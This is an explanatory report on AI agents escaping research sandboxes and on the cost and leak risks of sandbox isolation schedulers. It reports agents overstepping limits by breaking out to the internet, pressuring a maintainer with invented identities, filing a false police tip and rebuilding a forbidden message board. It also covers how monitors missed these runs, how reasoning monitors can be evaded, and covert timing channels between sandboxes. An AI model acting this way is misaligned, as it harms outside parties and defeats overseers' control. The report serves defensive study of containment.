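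In one case the institute reported on August 4, Mythos 5, again without its cyber safeguards, invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malware. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's later review found the model very difficult to divert, even after the company told it that it was dealing with real people. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic now plans to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

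An agent doesn't need hacking skills to cause this kind of harm. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident in October and changed the model's training.

A similar case followed in October, after months of publicity about such failures. Trajectory Labs, a research company, gave online agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, the agents repeatedly probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization. Epoch AI detected the activity itself but could not confirm which model was responsible.

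### A network filter that failed after the first repairs

On September 20, a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a configuration error in the network filter and gained limited internet access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, notes that this happened despite the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1, so it must have noticed the problem about when it happened, much faster than in July. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed, so stopping the model was apparently harder. OpenAI has since taken its frontier training environments off the live internet and built a new central stop control.

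### Bad configuration or inherent weakness

Some critics blame careless engineering and argue that a sandbox with no internet access, no shared credentials and up-to-date software would have contained the agents. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to Inc. Russia, the suit alleges that the company knew of the risks but did not isolate its experimental systems adequately. Anthropic partly agrees with the critics about its own incidents, which it believes would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

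Others argue that sufficiently capable agents will find flaws in whatever they can reach. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and calls for several independent controls. Anthropic describes secure infrastructure as only one of several necessary layers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, goes further, saying OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

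Both sides have a stake in the matter. OpenAI's lapses look more excusable if its agents were exceptionally capable, and the attorney general has to show that the company could have prevented the harm.

The incidents themselves support a mixture of the two views:

| Case | Evidence of bad configuration | Evidence of inherent weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Package service at OpenAI | Ignored warnings; a known kernel flaw still present | Previously unknown flaws; a new way out within a day of the restart |
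| Message board at OpenAI | One credential for all agents | Agents built a new board after OpenAI removed the credential |
| Open test environments at Anthropic and Meta | An internet connection that nobody intended | None |
| Internet access granted by the UK institute | None, because the access was deliberate | None, because the agents broke no sandbox |
| Network filter at OpenAI, September | A configuration error | The error survived two months of security work |

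Careful configuration would have prevented the Anthropic and Meta cases with almost no effort, which is the best argument for it. Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations for escapes and found no run in which a model broke out of the company's own sandbox to reach outside resources, although models did use several configuration errors inside it.

The best evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI's own tests during the autumn pause, when the company set teams of agents to attack its strengthened research environment. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found misconfigured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source components that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training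 environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings.

By March 2026, models tested on SandboxEscapeBench had escaped sandboxes by exploiting known misconfigurations, but they had failed the hardest kernel-level cases. OpenAI's results from the autumn suggest that this limit no longer applies to the strongest agents, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

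Good configuration would have prevented many of the disclosed incidents, but an operator with highly capable agents shouldn't rely on it alone. OpenAI's sandboxes arguably still had too many services within reach, which is a good reason to remove services and agrees with the advice to limit an agent's reach. Even then, a sandbox depends on some software, if only a hypervisor, and its maintainers keep changing it. OpenAI points out that several harmless-looking changes can combine to open a gap. If so, an operator has to keep re-establishing correct configuration, and an agent that searches constantly may find each lapse before the operator does.

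### Repairs and how well they work

Both companies block internet access by default in their riskiest tests and now use agents to look for weaknesses in their sandboxes. Anthropic asks outside testers to have the model under test examine its sandbox and then try to escape, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. Testers should tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. They should also confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a false claim that there is no internet may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

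The repairs also include automatic stops. Anthropic built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI monitors a model's reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The new central control can then stop a model's output within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

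If everything works, OpenAI should be able to stop a dangerous run about an hour after a monitor flags it. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents reached the internet more than three days before their first success against Hugging Face. OpenAI says its present monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, the company improved those monitors after studying this attack, so this is weaker evidence than detecting a new one would be.

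Anthropic ran several monitors over the records of its first three incidents. The new blocking classifier caught the behavior reliably. The table shows results for two monitors Anthropic had built for other purposes: Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier to review actions before they run, and an offline monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards.

| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Result of the offline monitor |
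|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% with the model's reasoning removed |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model remarked on the harm |

Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, which led the offline monitor to judge its actions harmless. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can thus repeat the model's mistake, so it is not fully independent of the model. The problem may grow, since OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than its predecessor in some tests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

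Training may also make models less likely to cross a boundary. Anthropic simulated a sandbox and its surroundings, then gave models tasks they could complete only by probing or breaking the sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 percent of runs, the newer Opus 5 in 15 percent, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic is cautious about how far its simulated tests predict behavior on real systems.

Outside checks of the repairs have only begun. OpenAI reported that its attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out routes that take more effort to exploit. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier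 AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

In November, OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other evaluators access to internal models and monitoring systems, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. METR's work includes assessing monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI can still withhold some material for security or intellectual property reasons.

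### Counting the runs in which nothing happened

Case reports show that an escape is possible, but not how likely it is. Estimating the likelihood also requires counting the runs in which an agent could have escaped but didn't. The result depends heavily on which runs are included. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The UK institute found unsanctioned actions in one run in 12, a rate nearly 2,000 times higher.

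The two figures measure different things. The institute gave its agents internet access and counted every unsanctioned action, while Anthropic searched for unauthorized access in runs that might have had internet access. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. But that set includes many ordinary tasks in which the model had little reason to leave its sandbox, so dividing four incidents by 481 million would make escapes look misleadingly rare.

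The number of disclosures is also a poor measure of risk. California's suit cites at least 80 incidents at OpenAI, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, but one incident can affect several organizations. Disclosures also rose sharply after July, partly because companies had started searching old records. For example, Australia's prime minister announced in September that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health-statistics portal in June. Agents may have been escaping at a similar rate before the searches began.

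To settle whether correct configuration is enough, researchers would have to finalize the configuration before the agents start. Otherwise, anyone could call whatever flaw the agents find a configuration error, and no test could show that correct configuration isn't enough. Independent engineers could build a sandbox to a published standard and certify it. Researchers would then test increasingly capable agents in it, with product safeguards off and some impossible tasks, since the worst escapes happened under these conditions. A sealed outer network with imitation targets would keep a successful escape from harming anyone.

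Some runs would use the certified sandbox, some the same sandbox with one deliberate error, and some the certified sandbox inside a second boundary of a different kind. If misconfiguration is the only problem, agents should often escape from the faulty sandbox but almost never from the certified one, however capable they are. If the weakness is inherent, escapes from the certified sandbox should become more common as agents improve or get more time, and the second boundary should prevent many of them.

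Showing that escapes are rare would take a very large number of runs. If no agent escapes in *n* independent runs, researchers can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 runs without an escape, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 900 escapes a day on a platform like DSec, which runs 3 million sandboxes a day. To lower that limit to one a day, researchers would need 9 million runs without an escape, and they would have to repeat the test for each more capable model.

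## What isolation costs and how schedulers reduce it

A second boundary around every sandbox would protect against some undiscovered flaws, but it would also use memory and processor time. If strong isolation uses too much of either, operators will choose weaker sandboxes or let sandboxes share more than they should. How often this happens depends on how much overhead a boundary adds and how much of that overhead a scheduler can remove without weakening the boundary.

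### Mostly idle, with short bursts

An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. Its sandbox does no work during the wait but still occupies memory, because it has to keep the agent's files and running programs. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured memory use in 144 runs of Claude Code on coding tasks in containers. The agent's own software used a steady 185 MB or so. When the agent ran tests or installed packages, memory use rose to between 500 MB and 2 GB for a second or two. In the most extreme run, it peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB.

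Memory, not processor time, therefore limited how many agents fit on a machine. The test machine had 128 GB of memory. If an operator reserves 2 to 4 GB for each agent's peak, 32 to 64 agents fit, and together they use less than 36 percent of the processor capacity. If every agent stayed at 185 MB, almost 700 would fit.

An operator can use this gap, as DSec does, by promising sandboxes more resources in total than the machine has (*overcommit*). If many sandboxes burst at once, the kernel can run out of memory and kill a process, and an agent can lose everything it hasn't saved. Bursts are hard to predict from past runs. In three runs of one task, the agent wrote a different solution each time and took 402, 222 and 259 seconds.

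*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* reports similar data from production at DeepSeek. About 90 percent of sandboxes use on average no more than 5 percent of the processor capacity they request. Half of the containers last longer than 17.4 minutes, and one in a hundred lasts more than three hours, so they hold idle memory for a long time.

Some agents need far less memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes general-purpose containers that use about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at their peak. On a machine with 2 TB of memory, 512 of these containers use only 5 percent of it. For jobs like these, an operator has little to gain from overcommitting memory.

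### When the price of a boundary matters

An agent's operator pays for the model as well as the sandboxes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both costs in *TideSand*, using Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, without the tasks that need a graphics processor. The sandboxes' processors and memory accounted for 16.4 percent of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5 percent with GPT-6.1 Sol, and 74.2 percent with the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

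DSec gives a rough idea of how much memory a stronger boundary adds. One of its machines, with about 1.6 TB of memory, has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs, which is roughly 0.5 GB per container and 2 GB per microVM. This fourfold difference doesn't precisely measure the boundary's memory overhead, because the two kinds of sandbox do different work and DSec's containers already run inside shared virtual machines. The table uses it as the higher of two illustrative figures.

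| Model | Sandboxes' share of total cost | Increase in total cost if sandboxes cost twice as much | Increase if they cost four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 16.4% | 16% | 49% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.5% | 34% | 101% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.2% | 74% | 223% |

Many operators could accept even the higher price as a surcharge on GPT-6 Sol, but it would more than triple the bill for GPT-6 Luna. Operators of cheap models therefore have the strongest reason to economize on isolation, yet these models are still capable enough to do damage. GPT-6 Luna scored 73 percent and GPT-6 Sol 83 percent in the results that Li and colleagues collected for Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older version of the test.

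The pressure will probably grow. Among models that scored at least 50 percent on that older test, the lowest price fell from $4.50 per million tokens for November 2025 releases to $0.11 for July 2026 releases, while cloud prices for processors and memory barely changed.

### Preparing a sandbox while the model is still writing

A *cold start* is the delay while a new sandbox is prepared. In *SpecBox*, Zhang, Wo and colleagues (2026) measured it for 32 tool environments, including a browser and a database. Most took 2 to 4 seconds, and the slowest took about 20.

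These delays are much longer than the fraction of a second that a bare container or microVM needs, because the tool inside must also load its software and connect to the agent. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that preparation took 31 to 48 percent of the total time in their tasks, mostly because the container software had to adjust file ownership in images of several gigabytes. Replacing a container with a microVM would add little time to many cold starts, which weakens one common argument against stronger boundaries.

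SpecBox hides the delay by preparing a sandbox before the agent requests it. Zhang and colleagues divide the time for one step of an agent's work into five parts:

*T*(step) = *T*(context) + *T*(generation) + *T*(preparation) + *T*(data) + *T*(tool)

Suppose the model takes 0.5 seconds to read its context and 6 seconds to generate text. The runtime then takes 3 seconds to prepare the sandbox, moving data in and out takes 0.2 seconds, and the tool runs for 2 seconds, for a total of 11.7 seconds. If SpecBox can predict which tool the model will request after 2 seconds of generation, it can start preparing the sandbox 4 seconds before the model finishes. Preparation then adds no delay, and the step takes 8.7 seconds. In general, if preparation starts *h* seconds before the model finishes, the agent waits max(0, *T*(preparation) − *h*) seconds for the sandbox.

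To guess the tool, two small programs read the model's text as it appears. One looks for words typical of each tool, and the other compares the text with descriptions of the tools. SpecBox starts preparing as soon as either finds a match. The researchers tested how many typical words the first program should require:

| Words required | Wrong guesses in 100 runs | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 787 ms |
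| 2 | 5 | 323 ms |
| 3 | 3 | 622 ms |

Requiring one word causes too many wrong guesses, while waiting for three loses much of the head start. A wrong guess wastes memory but has no side effects outside the machine, because SpecBox doesn't run the tool until the agent requests it.

A head start of 4 seconds isn't enough for a sandbox that takes 20 seconds to start, so SpecBox also predicts the next tool while the current one is running. It counts how often each tool has followed each other tool, and adds one to every count so that rare sequences don't get a probability of zero. Suppose there are 32 tools, and an agent has used the paper-search tool 68 times, followed 60 times by the document reader. The estimated probability that the document reader comes next is (60 + 1) / (68 + 32), or 61 percent. SpecBox prepares at most one predicted sandbox per step, and only if the probability is at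 least 60 percent and the sandbox is slow to start. If the previous tool runs for 2 seconds, the head start for the 20-second sandbox grows to 8.5 seconds, and the agent still waits 11.5 seconds.

The researchers replayed 200 agent sessions to compare SpecBox with two simpler arrangements. At 20 requests per second, the P99 latency (the time within which 99 percent of sessions finished) was 88.7 seconds with SpecBox, 2.9 times lower than the 257.2 seconds measured when the runtime created each sandbox on request. SpecBox also stores results and transfers data faster, which accounts for part of the gain.

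The paper gives SpecBox's peak memory as 49.4 GiB, compared with 80.6 GiB for sandboxes that run permanently. It claims a reduction of 45.9 percent, but these figures give 38.7 percent. Creating sandboxes on request needed only 40.4 GiB, so SpecBox uses about a fifth more memory than that method but avoids most of its delay.

Preparing sandboxes early doesn't weaken isolation, since an agent can still get a fresh one. But an attacker could waste memory by planting text that leads a model to mention many tools, because SpecBox might prepare sandboxes for all of them. An operator should therefore limit how many sandboxes one agent can trigger.

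### Taking memory back from idle sandboxes

MicroVMs waste memory that containers don't, because each guest kernel keeps its own copy of the files it has read and the host keeps another. Hundreds of microVMs started from the same image can hold hundreds of copies of the same libraries. DSec lets them all read one copy in the host's memory. In DSec's tests, this sharing cut peak memory use by 40.2 percent, although processor load briefly peaked at 41.4 percent, up from a peak of 26.5 percent.

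A separate DSec mechanism returns memory to the host when it holds file data that the guest hasn't used recently. This left peak memory use about the same but reduced memory use over the whole run by 21.2 percent. With both mechanisms, each guest keeps its own kernel, so an operator can keep the stronger isolation and still reduce its overhead.

DSec also fetches data from a container's image only when a program first needs it. In a sample of its containers, programs read only 4 to 13 percent of the data in their images. With this approach, a burst of 8,192 containers finished its tasks in about 35 minutes, compared with more than an hour when each machine downloaded complete images first.

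A more drastic way to save memory is to delete idle sandboxes. The *TenonAgent* runtime (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) does this when memory is short and rebuilds the sandbox before the agent's next tool call. Before deleting a sandbox, it checks that everything the agent needs is on disk. It keeps the sandbox if the check fails or a required program is still running.

TenonAgent also decides when a tool call may start. It predicts the call's average and peak memory use and charges the call an amount in between:

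charge = (1 − *α*) × average + *α* × peak

*α* is the share of the memory budget that other calls have already taken. Suppose a call will probably use 300 MB on average and 1,500 MB at its peak. The charge is 300 MB on an empty machine, 900 MB when other calls have taken half the budget, and 1,500 MB when they have taken all of it. TenonAgent charges more on a fuller machine because a wrong prediction would do more harm there.

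In the researchers' tests, every task succeeded even in bursts that overcommitted memory by 8.6 times, and work finished up to 5.5 times faster than without any control. They report consistent benefits for both Docker containers and Firecracker microVMs, which is good evidence that saving memory doesn't require weak isolation. Rebuilding may also help security a little because it removes any hostile process left by an earlier command, although hostile files in the saved workspace would survive.

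### Overcommit can falsify what an agent measures

Some agents run experiments whose results depend on the machine's speed. Suppose an agent is trying to make a program faster. It expects ten cores but receives only six because other sandboxes are busy. The new version runs without crashing and produces correct output, but its measured speed is misleadingly low, so the agent discards a good idea.

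Li and colleagues define *tool-call fidelity* as how closely a call's result and duration match those of the same call in a sandbox that gets all the resources it was allocated. They tested the effect on AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents speed up algorithms, by scoring the same finished programs under different schedulers. They compared these scores with those under *strict reservation*, where the scheduler sets aside each sandbox's full allocation for as long as the sandbox exists.

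| Scheduler | Average change in score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reservation, repeated | +1% | 5% |
| Simple overcommit | +77% | 278% |
| TideSand | −4% | 14% |

The scores under simple overcommit are nearly useless because the programs were identical and only the activity of neighboring workloads changed. Such errors could also affect training, since a model might learn from scores that depend on how busy the machine was.

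**Delaying tool calls.** TideSand, the researchers' own scheduler, makes calls wait until the machine has room for them. A proxy between the agent and the model holds back any part of the model's reply containing a command that might need much processor time. The agent can't distinguish this from a slow model, and the call runs at full speed once it starts. File reads and small edits don't wait for processor capacity.

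TideSand must decide how many cores to set aside for each call. Let *L* be the sandbox's limit, *d* the predicted demand, and *g* the sandbox's background use between calls. The prediction is the highest peak among the sandbox's last three heavy calls. TideSand reserves

- *L*, if *d* ≥ *L*/2;
- the larger of *d* and *g*, otherwise.

For a sandbox with a limit of eight cores, the rule gives these results:

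| Predicted demand (*d*) | Background use (*g*) | Cores reserved |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

TideSand reserves all eight cores for a call predicted to need at least half of them, because such a call may be able to use them all and would have had them all under strict reservation. The rule is riskiest just below this threshold. If a call is predicted to need 3.9 cores, TideSand reserves only 3.9. If the call then uses eight, it takes 4.1 cores that the scheduler may have counted on for other work.

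A call can start if the sum of three quantities is at most 70 percent of the machine's cores: the measured load, an allowance for calls that have only just started, and the new call's reservation. On a machine with 56 cores, the limit is 39.2. If the measured load is 30 cores and the allowance is 3, a call that reserves 8 cores has to wait because it would bring the total to 41, but a call that reserves 3 can start. The allowance prevents many calls from starting at once on the basis of the same free capacity. DSec's placement engine corrects for outdated load reports in a similar way.

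**Recovering from wrong predictions.** When sandboxes fill more than 90 percent of memory, TideSand moves data to disk from sandboxes that are waiting for the model, and reads it back before their next tool call. If the processors stay above 85 percent load for three seconds, it can also stop a heavy call, restore that sandbox to a checkpoint, and run the call again later. In the tests, it stopped and reran fewer than 0.5 percent of calls.

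After any rollback, a call that has already sent an email or made a payment may do so again, so operators should exclude such calls from this mechanism or protect them with idempotency keys.

The researchers tested TideSand with two models on three benchmarks, with up to 400 sandboxes waiting for one server. It completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as strict reservation, with similar fidelity. However, strict reservation is an easy baseline to beat. The AlgoTune sandboxes requested eight cores each, so only seven fit on the server's 56 available cores at once. In another test, processor use under strict reservation averaged 23 percent of capacity over six hours.

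At similar throughput, TideSand's fidelity was 7 to 44 percent higher than that of other forms of overcommit. All of these tests replayed recorded model replies, so they don't show how live agents would respond to the different measurements they would receive.

One rival method was the controller from Zheng and colleagues' *AgentCgroup*, which slows or freezes less important calls when memory is short. Zheng and colleagues tested it with three replayed workloads that needed slightly more memory than the machine allowed. The kernel killed one of them without the controller, but all three finished with it. In Li and colleagues' tests, only 52 to 84 percent of calls ran at close to their normal speed under this controller. Slowing a call prevents a crash, but it makes measurements taken during the call unreliable. Li and colleagues had to adapt the controller to their own software, so the comparison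 may not be entirely fair to it.

An operator who now reserves resources strictly could perhaps adopt microVMs and better scheduling together without paying more, because the saving of 3.8 to 10 times from better scheduling is about equal to or larger than the extra cost of microVMs. This is untested, since TideSand's experiments used containers, although Li and colleagues expect its design to work with microVMs. An operator who already overcommits heavily, as DeepSeek does, already has most of that saving and would pay the full extra cost of microVMs.

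### Protecting urgent work from its neighbors

Some agents need answers quickly, such as one that plays a game with a time limit for each move. DSec gives their sandboxes priority, so background work runs only when no urgent work needs the processor. This alone helped little because each core has two *hardware threads*, which can run two programs at the same time but share the core's computing units. Background work on one thread can therefore still slow an urgent program on the other.

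DSec therefore also uses *core scheduling*, a Linux feature that keeps unrelated background work off the second thread while an urgent sandbox uses the first. In a test with a chess program, background work occupied half the machine's capacity. Without protection, each step took 45.2 percent longer than with no background work. Priority alone improved the time by at most 3.4 percent. Both measures together reduced the slowdown to 17.3 percent.

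The remaining slowdown comes mainly from lower clock speeds on a busy processor and from competition for memory bandwidth and the processor's shared *cache*, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The protection also wastes some processor capacity, because the second thread has to stay idle when the urgent sandbox isn't using it.

### What each saving may give up in isolation

In this literature, "isolation" often means that one agent doesn't slow another down. Zheng and colleagues report better isolation between customers in this sense, which doesn't show whether hostile code can read another customer's data. The experiments on DSec, SpecBox, TideSand and AgentCgroup measure speed, memory, cost or the accuracy of results, but not containment, and SpecBox is explicitly not designed to handle malicious agents or sandbox escapes. These experiments therefore wouldn't reveal whether a change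 that saves time, memory or money also makes a leak easier.

DSec reuses containers to avoid cold starts for short function calls, but it doesn't guarantee that it removes everything a task leaves behind. DeepSeek's agents have searched the platform for leftover answers. A reused container could plausibly leak information from one task to the next, but DeepSeek reports no case of this.

A similar problem arises when agents build environments for other agents, because the sandbox an agent saves as a starting point for later tasks might contain a reference answer. DeepSeek removes leftover data before saving and gives builders and later agents separate accounts. For tasks that involve secrets, preparing a fresh sandbox early seems a better way to avoid the delay than reusing an old one.

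MicroVMs that share one copy of a file in memory can only read it, so a hostile guest can't use it to change another guest's programs. But the sharing could plausibly leak information through timing. A file already in memory opens faster than one on disk, so an agent might learn that a neighbor has recently used a particular library. Two cooperating agents might also use this difference to send messages, with one reading a certain file to signal a 1 and leaving it alone to signal a 0. This is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described.

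DSec's developers don't report any leak of this sort, or any test for one. Because DSec keeps different users on different machines, a leak would mainly be between one user's own agents. That would still matter to an operator who puts agents in separate sandboxes to keep them from coordinating. OpenAI had done this, but its agents found a shared place to write.

DSec's chess test shows that neighbors on sibling processor threads affect each other's speed, and some of the effect remains even with both protections. Lampson's covert channel through changes in a machine's speed relies on this effect, but the chess test did not include an attempt to send or steal information.

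DSec uses core scheduling to protect urgent work from delays rather than to prevent data leaks. Background sandboxes can still share a core with one another. To prevent leaks, an operator would have to keep all mutually untrusted sandboxes, including background ones, from sharing a core, and would lose more capacity to idle threads.

SpecBox stores the results of tool calls and can return one when an agent makes a similar request to the same tool. Each stored entry contains the tool's name, a standardized form of the request, a numerical representation of the request's meaning, and a reference to the result. The paper does not list the user among these fields. If two employees' agents share a cache and both ask for "my latest salary statement", the second employee might receive the first one's statement.

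This leak is plausible but not demonstrated. The paper doesn't state that different users share a cache, and it relies on existing access controls to keep customers out of each other's memory. A shared cache could also spread a planted instruction to every agent that reads the poisoned result. If an administrator withdraws someone's access to a document, an old copy might remain available in the cache.

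Adding the user and their current permissions to each entry would prevent the first leak and help with the last. It would also reduce the savings, since agents could no longer reuse other users' results. Operators can limit the risk further by accepting only exact matches. In SpecBox's test with repeated requests, exact matching found a stored result for 33.6 percent of them and similarity matching for 37.4 percent. The average wait fell from 413 milliseconds to 234 with exact matching and 142 with similarity matching. Exact matching saved about two thirds as much time as similarity matching, without the risk of confusing two requests that look alike.

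The schedulers also collect sensitive data. TideSand's proxy records every request and reply between the agents and their models, and its memory swapping writes the contents of a sandbox's memory, which can include passwords, to the host's disk. An operator would have to protect these records and the swapped memory as carefully as a credential broker.

### Measuring cost and containment together

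Researchers would have to measure cost and containment in the same experiment to find out whether strong isolation is affordable. They could run the same agent tasks on identical machines in containers, gVisor and microVMs. For each sandbox type, they would switch page sharing, container reuse, thread sharing and result caching on and off separately, and record the cost per completed task, P99 latency and tool-call fidelity.

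During the same runs, the researchers would put a random secret in one sandbox and instruct a capable agent in a neighboring sandbox to find it. In other runs, two agents would try to pass a message across the boundary, which is easier and would give an upper estimate of the leak. The researchers should also include one sandbox setup with a known leak, because if the agents fail to find that one, their failure elsewhere is little evidence that the other setups are secure.

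The result would be a rate in bits per second, which an operator could compare with the value of the data. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in a little over four minutes, so a DSec container that runs for the median lifetime of 17.4 minutes could leak four such keys. To leak less than one key in that time, the rate would have to be below about a quarter of a bit per second.

The experiment would measure both how much money each optimization saves and how much information it leaks. If page sharing cuts memory use by 40 percent and leaks a thousandth of a bit per second, most operators should probably accept it, but if it leaks ten bits per second, they should allow it only among sandboxes that may see the same data. The experiment would also show how much microVMs cost when different users share nothing. If they cost about as much as densely packed containers, operators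 have no good reason to accept the weaker isolation of containers. If they cost several times as much, operators will have to reserve them for the jobs that could do the most harm.
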